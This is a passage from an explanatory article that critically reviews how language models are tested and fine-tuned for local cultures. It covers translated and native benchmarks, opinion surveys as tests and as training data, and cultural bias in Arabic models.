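The result was strongest for Skolprov, where translated MMLU explained another 12.8% of the variation (plausible range 3.8% to 25.3%), most of what size and reading skill had missed. This makes sense because a large part of Skolprov is medicine and mathematics, which MMLU also covers. The improvement appeared in every check for Skolprov, the Estonian school exams, the Lithuanian questions and the Norwegian quiz. It was less stable for the Danish tests and INCLUDE's Estonian questions, where it sometimes depended on a single family of models.

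Thellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement for SwedishFacts. If the translated exam added nothing, chance would still produce a gain this large about one time in four, but that doesn't prove it adds nothing. When they also accounted for each model's English MMLU score, they found weak evidence that the Swedish translation helped a little.

The difference in format between SwedishFacts and translated MMLU could explain the Swedish result, even if an American exam in Swedish can measure knowledge of Sweden. SwedishFacts was the only test without answer options, so a model had to produce the name or event itself, whereas in MMLU it only had to choose from a list. Some models may be good at eliminating implausible options and bad at recalling facts, and this alone could separate the two scores. The Danish tests give some support to the other explanation, that local content matters,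 because they are multiple-choice and almost entirely local, and translated MMLU added little there too. The Norwegian quiz is evidence against it, since the quiz is nearly as local and the translated exam predicted it well. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help to separate the two explanations, as would an open-ended test with little local content.

The proportion of local questions is therefore a poor guide on its own. INCLUDE's Estonian questions need little local knowledge, yet they matched the translated exam worse than the Norwegian quiz did. This may be because there are only 224 of them, which makes their scores noisy. The proportions are approximate because GPT-5.2 assigned the labels. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a sample of 500 questions, and most of its mistakes were neutral questions that it labelled sensitive.

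### How people make native benchmarks

The easiest way to make a native benchmark is to collect existing exams. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did this for *INCLUDE*, which Barth and Rehm describe as a collection of 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages. Teachers and examiners have already written such questions for local people, so nobody has to translate them or invent a marking scheme.

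But exams differ from country to country. As the table shows, 69% of INCLUDE's Lithuanian questions require local knowledge, compared with 17% of its Estonian ones. If a model scores higher in Estonian, the questions may just be easier or more familiar. Native benchmarks therefore lack the comparability that made translation attractive.

Exams also cover only what examiners choose to ask, and benchmarks built from them can include only what copyright holders allow. Son and colleagues had to remove many questions on medicine, finance and the Korean language from KMMLU for copyright reasons. Published exams can also end up in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Son and colleagues found that the models they checked could not recall KMMLU's questions, but later models may have seen them.

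Hupkes and Bogoychev's MultiLoKo contains locally sourced questions in 31 languages, along with human and machine translations, so a model can be tested on the same question in two languages. The language of the question substantially affected whether the 11 models they tested answered correctly, so a model may be able to produce a fact in one language but not in another. A test with only local questions in the local language couldn't distinguish this problem from the model lacking the fact altogether.

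The most expensive approach is to hire experts to write new questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. Each question has a list of things a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. Another AI model marks the answers, so a blind spot in that model could still affect the scores.

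OpenAI tested questions on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. It did this because top models already score so highly on translated MMLU that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and easy questions would have had the same problem.

Selecting questions this way makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong. B answered 24 of these correctly, so it scores 60% on the new benchmark while A scores zero, even though the two models did equally well on the original 100 questions.

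OpenAI acknowledges that its filter could put its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies, and it plans to use IndQA mainly to track improvement within a family of models. But if B were A's successor, the same selection would make B look like a great improvement. The real effect is smaller than in this example, because a question was kept only if most of several models failed it, and models from one company probably make many of the same mistakes. A score of, say, 40% on IndQA also doesn't mean that a model gives Indians bad answers 60% of the time, since the benchmark leaves out most of the questions that the models could already answer.

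Son and colleagues used a similar filter to make a harder version of KMMLU, keeping questions that at least one of four models had answered incorrectly. The four included HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, so the filter did not rely on only one company's models.

### When a translated exam is good enough

A translated exam is a reasonable substitute when the knowledge it tests is the same everywhere and native speakers have checked the translation. A hospital in Gothenburg can learn a lot about which models understand pharmacology from American questions translated into Swedish, but those questions don't test whether a model knows which drugs Swedish law allows a nurse to prescribe.

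A translated exam also works for roughly sorting models. In three of the seven pairs of translated and local exams that Thellmann and colleagues tested, the same five of 29 models scored highest on both. Translated exams were much worse at identifying the very best models. For Skolprov, where the rankings agreed most closely, only one model was in the top three on both tests. The leading models may have been nearly tied, but a buyer who picks the model that scores highest on a translated exam can't assume it would also score highest on the local one.

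Translated exams are less reliable for measuring how well a model serves a place than for ranking models, because two tests can rank models in the same order even if every model does much worse on one of them. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that using local questions instead of ones translated from English could change the best models' scores by more than 20 points. It also drastically changed which languages seemed difficult. A 20-point gap between English and Yoruba on translated MMLU could therefore be much larger or smaller than the gap Yoruba speakers would notice.

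Translated exams are least suitable for testing whether local data has corrected a bias. On KMMLU as a whole, GPT-4 scored 60% and HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, scored 53%, but on Korean history HyperCLOVA X scored 44% and GPT-4 35%. An exam without Korean history would have missed that advantage. Thellmann and colleagues compared different models with one another, so their results don't show whether a translated exam would detect the change in a single model after training on local text. If that text taught the model mainly about Swedish politicians and festivals, its translated MMLU score might not change. The translated exam would still be useful for checking that the model had not lost knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

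A local test can be inexpensive to make, even for a language as small as Estonian, which has around a million native speakers. Lillepalu and Alumäe made one of their tests by scanning 400 cards from an Estonian quiz board game, which gave them 800 questions, most of them highly specific to Estonia.

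## Opinion surveys as a test and as training data

Unlike exam questions, opinion questions such as "How important is God in your life?" have no right answer. Researchers who want to know whose opinions a model expresses therefore compare its answers with people's answers, usually those in the World Values Survey. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and its questionnaire exists in more than 50 languages.

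Developers can also train models on the survey. It is local data in the sense that people in each country answered it, it already exists, and fine-tuning on it costs a few dollars. This makes it convenient for testing whether local data corrects a bias, but the same survey may then supply both the training data and the test.

### Measuring the distance

The tester gives the model a survey question and a description of the person it should answer as, such as a Slovak woman in her forties with a degree. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester asks the question many times and records the percentage of times the model gives each answer. The tester then compares these percentages with those of real respondents.

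Comparing averages isn't enough. In this invented example, people rate the importance of religion from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important).

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both rows average 2.5, but the model never gives the answers that 80% of the people chose.

The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by measuring what share of the answers has to move, and how far, to turn one row into the other. Here 40% has to move one step from 2 to 1, and another 40% one step from 3 to 4, which makes 0.8 steps. The maximum on this scale is 3 steps, which would occur if everyone answered 1 and the model always answered 4. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised distance, 0.8 / 3 = 0.27, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

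For a scale with *K* answers, let *P*(*k*) be the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *Q*(*k*) the same share for the model. The normalised distance is the sum of |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)| for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1, divided by *K* − 1. In the example, the three differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4.

The measure favors models that avoid extreme answers. A model that always answered 4 would give the same answer as 40% of these people, but its distance would be 0.5, nearly twice that of the model that never gives an extreme answer.

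*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an influential 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with survey data. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match for 71–81% of countries. This required no new data, so the models must already have learned something about those countries that they did not use by default.

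### Countries are not uniform

A national average can describe almost nobody. Americans' average answer to the question about God was 6.7 out of 10, but 39% of them answered 10, and a smaller cluster answered 1. A model that always answered 7 would be close to the average but would match neither group's answers.

Comparing full distributions helps, but it still groups people only by country. A retired farmer in Slovakia may have more in common with a retired farmer in Austria than with a student in Bratislava. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, to separate the influence of country from that of other social factors.

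A model also needs to match how people's opinions go together, because it could get the percentages right on each question and still combine the answers in ways that few people do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models answered related questions about cultural identity and national pride more consistently than people do.

### Answers that change with the wording

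Models answer survey questions less reliably than people do. A person who says that God is very important to them will probably say so again to a slightly friendlier interviewer. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models, using 30 versions of the instructions. The versions described the respondent in slightly different words and had a neutral, friendly or combative tone.

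The researchers placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries by their survey answers along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

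ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Each variation is measured as a standard deviation. If answers vary by 0.5 points across repeats, 0.7 across wordings and 1.0 across models, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.7) / 1.0 = 1.2, and noise could account for the model's apparent position. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

That threshold is strict. The usual way to combine two independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 0.86 in this example, and the model would pass. The ratio also rises when the models' answers are similar, so if all twelve gave nearly the same answer, it would be high even if that answer were far from what most Egyptians think. Nguyen and Ahmad's results are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that one model is slightly more Western than another, but a weaker reason to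 doubt that models lean Western in general. All ten models they could place on the map landed in the self-expression half. The other two refused to answer some of the questions.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews some older, more damaging evidence from a study in which 56 models took 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so their scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too. In another study the paper cites, GPT-4 chose the option in the same position on the list up to 92% of the time.

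### Do rankings hold when scores do not?

GYROval is a more careful test meant to avoid these problems. It replaces survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The model has to give advice, act as an agent, choose on someone's behalf or judge someone else's behaviour. Its score on one axis is the share of its choices that are secular, and its score on the other is the share that favour personal autonomy and equality over obedience.

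Didenko and colleagues gave the scenarios to 20 models and measured how consistently the models ranked when the role, the topic, the language or the randomness of the answers changed. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models come in the same order every time. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 on the autonomy axis and 0.51 on the secular axis, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. Eleven models also took the test in Russian, and between the two languages W was 0.95 and 0.90 on the same axes, compared with 0.50 by chance.

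The models' ranking was more stable across roles at the top than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both axes in every role, while T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the autonomy axis. Scores also varied widely by role, with models choosing the secular or autonomous option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but 57% of the time when acting as an agent.

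Stable rankings therefore do not help much in measuring a model's distance from a population, because that distance depends on the score. If a model's answers move by 20 points when its role changes, its measured distance from Poland depends on the role it was given.

Even the rankings may be stable partly because the options always appeared in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a program could identify the secular or autonomous option, that option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore appear to favor secular and autonomous choices in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it used. They also did not reword the scenarios or give the test to people.

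### Fifty questions and six dollars

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, used the World Values Survey as training data. They made a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures:

1. They picked 50 survey questions and took the average answer in each culture. Asked whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic version was to learn "strongly agree" and the American version "disagree".
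2. GPT-4 reworded the questions and supplied synonyms, and a filter removed rewordings whose meaning had drifted too far.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers, at a cost of about $6 per culture.

Fifty reviewers gave the rewordings an average of 4.6 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, though some rewordings changed it. For example, a statement about making one's parents proud became one about bringing "vanity" to them.

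The objection about treating countries as uniform applies even more strongly here, because "Arabic culture" was the average of Jordan and Iraq, and "Spanish culture" was the average of Mexico and Argentina. The Arabic version's answer of "strongly agree" to the question about political leaders would be taken to represent Jordanian women too.

Li and colleagues tested their models mostly on 59 sets of texts in nine languages, rather than on the survey. The models had to detect things such as hate speech, offensive language and spam. The culture-specific versions did 8.1% better than GPT-3.5 on average and about as well as GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, though results in Korean did not clearly improve. A single version trained on all nine cultures gained only a little over 4%, and Li and colleagues suspect that data from different cultures became mixed up.

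Training on opinions about political leaders may help a model recognise Arabic spam by making it give definite answers more often. In Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 sometimes responded that a sentence could not be judged without more context, whereas the fine-tuned versions usually gave a definite opinion. If a test accepts only definite answers, this change can raise a model's score, whichever country's opinions it has learned. This explanation is simpler than Li and colleagues' own, which relies on a psychological theory that people's behaviour follows from their attitudes.

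### The wrong culture works about as well

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, repeated the experiment with newer models and added a control. They trained a version for each of ten cultures and tested every version on every culture's texts. If the survey had taught each version something about its own culture's values, that version should have beaten the other nine on that culture's texts. They found no such pattern for Llama 3.1.

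They also counted invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

| Llama 3.1 | Score before | Score after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without instruction tuning | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| With instruction tuning | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to do what users ask. The model without instruction tuning improved, but probably at least partly because it gave more usable answers. The instruction-tuned model halved its invalid answers and still scored lower, which suggests that it got worse at judging the texts.

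The training also changed scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. The instruction-tuned Llama fell from 45.4 to an average of 42.8, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. The other Llama went from 35.1 to between 19.7, after training on Turkish answers, and 48.7, after training on Bengali ones. Survey answers about family and politics are unlikely to have taught it much of what MMLU tests. The training may have changed how well it followed the exam's instructions, so these swings aren't good evidence that it gained or lost knowledge.

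### A score for distinctiveness

To summarise how well each version suited its own culture, Adilazuarda and colleagues devised a score called C-DIST. Suppose the Turkish version scores 30 on Turkish texts, and the best of the ten versions scores 40 on them. The Turkish ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75. C-DIST is the average of these ratios over all the cultures:

C-DIST = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*i*, *i*) / max *M*(*j*, *i*)

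Here *M*(*j*, *i*) is the score of the version trained on culture *j* when tested on culture *i*, the maximum is over all versions *j*, and *n* is the number of cultures. If every version outscores the others on its own culture, the result is 1.

Ten identical copies of one model would also get a perfect score of 1, because each would tie for first place on its own culture's texts. A high score can therefore mean either that the versions suit their cultures well or that the training hardly changed them. A low score is more informative because it shows that some other culture's version often did better.

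Adilazuarda and colleagues then supplemented the survey answers with Wikipedia articles about each culture and with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate local norms.

| Model | Training data | C-DIST | Offensive texts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| | Survey and norms | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| | Survey, norms and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
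| Gemma 2 | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| | Survey and norms | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| | Survey, norms and Wikipedia | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| | Survey and norms | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| | Survey, norms and Wikipedia | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

The stories about norms raised Llama's C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 and made it much better at classifying offensive texts. Gemma and Qwen gained only 0.02 in C-DIST, which another training run might well reverse, and their classification scores barely changed. Adding Wikipedia as well removed Llama's gain in C-DIST and left the other two below their starting scores. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that the added narratives consistently improve distinctiveness, but in their table only the norms combined with the survey do so consistently.

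Llama's improvement is still the most encouraging result here for people who favour local data, and it makes some sense. A model can learn more about what would offend guests at a formal dinner from a story about how to behave there than from a national average on a four-point scale. But Gemma trained on the stories alone scored 8.1 on MMLU, far worse than guessing. It had probably stopped answering in the required form, so here too the scores partly measured how well the model followed instructions.

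### An American, a Polish and a Chinese model

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested and trained models on the World Values Survey itself. They used one question, which asks people to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, because answers differ widely between countries. The average was 2.8 in China, where 52% of people answered 1, 6.4 in Slovakia, and 6.7 in the United States.

The researchers divided respondents by country, sex, age and education into 72 profiles and dropped the nine with fewer than ten people, leaving 63. They then asked three models to answer as each profile 100 times. The models were Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Bielik, which a Polish open-source group developed. Poland was not in the latest wave of the survey, so Slovaks' answers served as proxy data for Poles'.

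| Average distance from people in | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models fitted its home country best. Qwen's fit to Chinese respondents was worse than any other model's fit to any group of respondents. Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8 even when told to answer as a Chinese person.

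Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that preference tuning is responsible. The people who judged Qwen's answers during training may have preferred polite answers about God to dismissive ones. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of Qwen from before preference tuning. Qwen was also much smaller than the other two models, with 4 billion parameters compared with 11 or 12 billion. The study used the survey in English.

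The other two models' good scores in China are less impressive than they look. A model that answered 1 every time would be only 0.20 away from the Chinese population, because the average person is 1.8 steps above 1 and the maximum distance is 9 steps. Czolgowski and Iyasele make a similar point, that such a lopsided distribution is easy to match. They also say that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every profile, which can't be true of the Chinese profiles, because always answering 7 would put it at least 0.47 away from the Chinese population, more than twice its actual score.

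### Who gained from the fine-tuning

Czolgowski and Iyasele next fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five profiles each model had matched worst. They could not fine-tune Gemma because the software they ran it on did not give them access to its weights. Bielik's profiles were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese men.

The researchers trained the models on each group's most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, excluding any about religion. This gave 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and training took less than 15 minutes. They then asked the models the question about God again.

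| Change in average distance | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five training profiles | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American profiles | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese profiles | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak profiles | −10.4% | +1.6% |

After training, Bielik's answers moved closer to those of all five target groups. But its answers for Chinese people also moved up the scale, away from their actual survey answers. Before training, the five groups it matched worst were all American, and three of them were aged 18 to 29. Afterwards, the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance rose by 251% to 0.439, higher than for any of the five American groups before training.

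The study's figures imply that Bielik's average distance across all 63 profiles rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245. The average distances for the three countries moved closer together, from a range of 0.17 to 0.29 to a range of about 0.22 to 0.28. As in the example of regions A and B, the gap between groups shrank while the overall error grew.

Bielik could tell the countries apart at least to some extent before the training, since it gave low answers for Chinese profiles. But the training examples came only from Americans, so none of them showed that its answers for Chinese profiles should stay the same. Training on all three countries at once might have avoided much of the damage.

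Qwen got worse for four of its five target groups, and the fifth barely changed. It also got worse for 16 of the other 18 Chinese profiles. With only five target groups, their average change could be chance, but there is no sign that training on Chinese answers brought Qwen's answers closer to those of Chinese respondents. Qwen improved instead for Americans, who were not in its training data.

### Less bias, or practice at surveys?

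Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik improved on questions about religion because it had learned how these groups of Americans tend to answer surveys in general and applied this to a new subject. Its training included no questions about religion, so the improvement could be mistaken for real cultural learning.

Qwen's results make that harder to believe. In the paper's detailed example, Chinese men over 65 with a medium level of education, Qwen's answers also moved up the scale, even though it had been trained on answers from some of the most secular people in the survey. If the training had conveyed how religious a group is, Qwen's answers should have moved down. Perhaps both models picked up something from the survey's format, such as a habit of choosing higher numbers. Leaving out the religious questions could not prevent this, because the training and the test still used the same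 style of question, descriptions of people and kind of numbered answer.

Almost any training can change a model's survey answers. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned a small, older model on 2,000 sentences at a time, then asked it 237 survey questions in 13 languages. Training on Wikipedia or news articles changed 7–35% of its answers, and training on the Bible or the Quran changed slightly more, 9–43%. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the text's meaning may not be the main cause. Since 2,000 sentences of Reuters news can change a model's answers, a change after training on Chinese opinions is weak evidence that the model has learned Chinese values.

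Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing on offensive texts, where familiarity with the survey could not directly improve a model's results. A model could still do better on that test by being more willing to answer.

Even a real improvement on the survey might not change what users see. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the correlation between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task was below 0.3. In another, a model's answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation with the values it expressed when completing everyday situations in its own words.

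A better experiment would train one copy of a model on Chinese people's answers and another on Americans' answers to the same questions. Both copies would get the same practice at surveys, so if the first matched Chinese people better than the second, the content of the answers would be the likely reason. The test should include a different survey and some ordinary requests, such as advice on a quarrel with one's parents. Adilazuarda and colleagues came closest to this with their test on offensive texts. When they trained Llama on the survey alone, using answers from the matching culture gave no clear advantage.

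## Arabic language models that prefer Western names and foods

A language model trained only on Arabic text offers a simple test of the argument for local data. If models favour Western culture because they were trained on too little Arabic, this one should hardly favour it at all. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 models, some trained only on Arabic and some multilingual. These models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about kinds of training than about the models people use today.

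The title comes from Arabic sentences that the researchers asked GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, an Arabic–English model, to complete. The models suggested alcoholic drinks even when a sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. In the mostly Muslim Arab world, people who go for a drink usually have coffee or tea.

### Filling in the blank

The researchers built a test called CAMeL. They collected 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs, and sorted them into Arab and Western with help from native speakers. They then took 628 sentences from Twitter and replaced the name in each with a blank. In 250 of these, only an Arab name makes sense, as when someone boasts about their Arab cooking and says what they made today. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about a terrible meal.

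The Cultural Bias Score compares every Arab name with every Western one and counts how often the model gives the Western name a higher probability of filling the blank. In this invented example, the sentence is about an Arab lunch, and the model's probabilities are in brackets.

| | Lasagne (2%) | Steak (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Makloube (4%) | Arab dish ahead | Arab dish ahead |
| Kabsa (1%) | Western dish ahead | Arab dish ahead |

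The Western dish is ahead in one pair out of four, so the score is 25%. With *N* Arab names *a*ᵢ and *M* Western names *b*ⱼ, the formula is

score = 100 × (number of pairs where *P*(*b*ⱼ) > *P*(*a*ᵢ)) / (*N* × *M*)

averaged over all the sentences. A good model should score close to 0% when the sentence calls for an Arab name, and a model that ranked names at random would score 50%. Every pair counts equally, so the model in the example scores 25% even though its favourite answer is Arab. A high score therefore doesn't show how often users would see a Western answer.

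| Model | Training languages | Arab setting | Neutral setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2, large | Arabic | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| mT5 | 101 languages | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Many | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM | 46 languages | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| Average of 11 Arabic-only versions | | 50.8% | 52.7% |
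| Average of 11 multilingual versions | | 54.8% | 54.8% |

Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western names, which seems fair for GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, but the average Arabic-only model did about as well as chance. The more serious failure is that the models hardly responded to the cultural setting. Telling a model that the cooking was Arab lowered the average bias score by 2 points for Arabic-only models and not at all for multilingual ones. Some categories were much worse than the average. XLM-R, a multilingual model, ranked churches above mosques 84% of the time in sentences about topics such as Ramadan prayers.

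Part of this may come from how the score handles long names. Models split many names into pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' probabilities. If a model gives the first half of a name a probability of 1% and the second half, given the first, 90%, the average is 45.5%. That is higher than the score of a one-piece name with a probability of 5%, although the model has only a 0.9% chance of producing the whole two-piece name. Models probably split foreign names spelled in Arabic letters into more pieces than Arab names, so averaging may have made the models' preferences look more Western than they are.

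Arabic-only training seemed to help, but only by about 4 points on average, and CAMeLBERT scored worse than several multilingual models. The models also differ in size and design, so a cleaner comparison is between AraBERT, an Arabic-only model, and a version trained further on 60 million Arabic tweets. With the extra training, the score rose from 49.3% to 50.3% for the smaller size and fell from 48.2% to 46.5% for the larger one. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

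Putting a few Arab names before the sentence lowered most models' scores, but adding a marker meaning "Arab" had little effect. So most of these models had learned something about Arab culture that they did not use by default. The same was true of the OpenAI models in the survey experiments.

### Arabic text about Western subjects

Arabic text may be a translation of an American web page or an Egyptian's article about Manchester United, so it is not necessarily local data. Naous and colleagues suggest that such text may be why even Arabic-only models do badly.

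To check this, the researchers trained a simple model on each of six Arabic collections. The model predicts the next word only from counts of four-word sequences, so its score reflects what is in the text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and on web pages. The models trained on local news and tweets had the least Western scores. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and the researchers cite a finding that a large share of web text is machine-translated.

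This result partly restores the argument for local data, because the Arabic-only models had also been trained on non-local data. But the test sentences were tweets, which presumably gave the Twitter collection an advantage. And when AraBERT's developers added tweets to its training data, its score barely changed.

The researchers found another hint of translation in the grammar. Arabic speakers often leave out "I", because the verb already shows who is speaking, but English needs it and translators tend to keep it. Removing "I" from the neutral sentences lowered nearly all the multilingual models' bias scores. The smaller AraBERT's score also fell, but by only 1.6 points.

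*Palm* (2025), which introduces a dataset on the cultures of 22 Arab countries, attributes the beer suggestion to a model trained on translated English text. Naous and colleagues offered translation only as a possible explanation and did not trace the suggestion to any particular text.

### The same names in Arabic and English

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) looked for other causes. Its expanded test, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 names and terms, each in Arabic and English. It adds a task in which the model reads a short text and has to pick out the place, dish or person mentioned. Only the name changes between versions of the text, so a difference in accuracy should come from the name.

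The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3 70B found the right name. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model did better on Western names.

| Category | Arab names, in Arabic | Western names, in Arabic | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 | −0.7 |
| Football clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 10.4 | 3.3 |
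| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dishes | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Places of worship | 82.5% | 83.0% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | −4.5 | −1.4 |

The gaps are large in three of the eight categories, and all three shrink in English. The model recognised the same Arab places 98.6% of the time in English, which counts against the explanation that it simply knows too little about them. But English scores were so high in every category that a large gap was hardly possible. In relative terms, the gap for places was wider in English, where the model made about 13 times as many errors on Arab places as on Western ones, compared with about 4 times as many in Arabic.

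*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of the field, criticizes Naous and Xu for giving examples of cultural bias without concretely defining it. This matters because CAMeL's score measures preference, while the new task measures accuracy. A model that misses the word "Makloube" in a text has made a mistake, but it has not shown a preference for a Western food such as lasagne.

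Comparing AceGPT-v2 with Llama 3.3 gives a rough idea of what more Arabic training does. AceGPT-v2 is an adaptation of Llama 3, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3. It recognised Arab dishes 88.6% of the time and Arab women's names 77.7% of the time, both better than Llama 3.3. It recognised Arab places 78.6% of the time, which was slightly worse. Its gap between Western and Arab places was smaller, at 11.4 points, but only because it did worse on Western places.

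### Why common Arab words cause trouble

A shortage of training data can explain why models struggle with rare names, but not why their accuracy in Arabic drops on very common ones. Naous and Xu counted how often each name occurs in the web text of multilingual C4, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Models struggled with names that occur fewer than ten times, especially those of people and dishes, and did best on names that occur between about a thousand and a hundred thousand times. Above a million occurrences, accuracy in Arabic fell sharply.

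Many of these common names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a dish of rice, vegetables and meat, but the same Arabic word means "flipped". A place name can be identical to the word for "proposed". "Lasagne", spelled in Arabic letters, only means the dish. If a model's training data contained the word "Makloube" a million times, 50,000 of them as the dish, and "lasagne" 1,000 times, it would mention Makloube the dish 50 times as often as lasagne. But 95% of the uses of the word "Makloube" would mean something else.

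To test this explanation, the researchers looked up the 100 most common place names in each Arab country in a dictionary to see which had other meanings. Even models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on names that did, but most models got close to 90% on the rest. Accuracy in Arabic was lowest, at 40–60%, for countries where many place names are ordinary words. It was highest for the Comoros, whose place names come from Comorian. Beirut is also easy in this respect, because its name comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic.

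English has fewer such problems, partly because it has capital letters, which Arabic lacks, to distinguish Mark from a mark. Naous and Xu measured how widely common first names spread across parts of speech, on a scale where 0 means that a word is always a noun and 2 means that it is equally often a noun, a verb, an adjective and something else. Arabic names scored 0.80 and English ones 0.10. English names scored only 0.27 without their capitals, so capitals explain a fairly small part of the difference.

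Other languages written in Arabic script may add to the confusion. The name of one Moroccan town looks like the Farsi word for "weight", and a multilingual model learns from both languages. Accuracy was lower for Arab names that appear more often in Farsi, Urdu, Kurdish, Pashto and Tajik text, particularly the names of places and dishes. But words that are common in Farsi are often common in Arabic too, so this may partly be the same effect measured twice.

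ARBERT was trained only on Arabic, so shared script cannot explain its results either. On the related task of marking place names in sentences, it had an F1 score of 60.5 out of 100 for Arab places and 89.3 for Western ones. This 28.9-point gap is slightly wider than the 27.3-point gap for XLM-R, which was trained on about a hundred languages.

### How the vocabulary gets built

Developers usually decide by counting how to cut text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. The most common method works like this:

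1. It starts with single characters, or the bytes that encode them.
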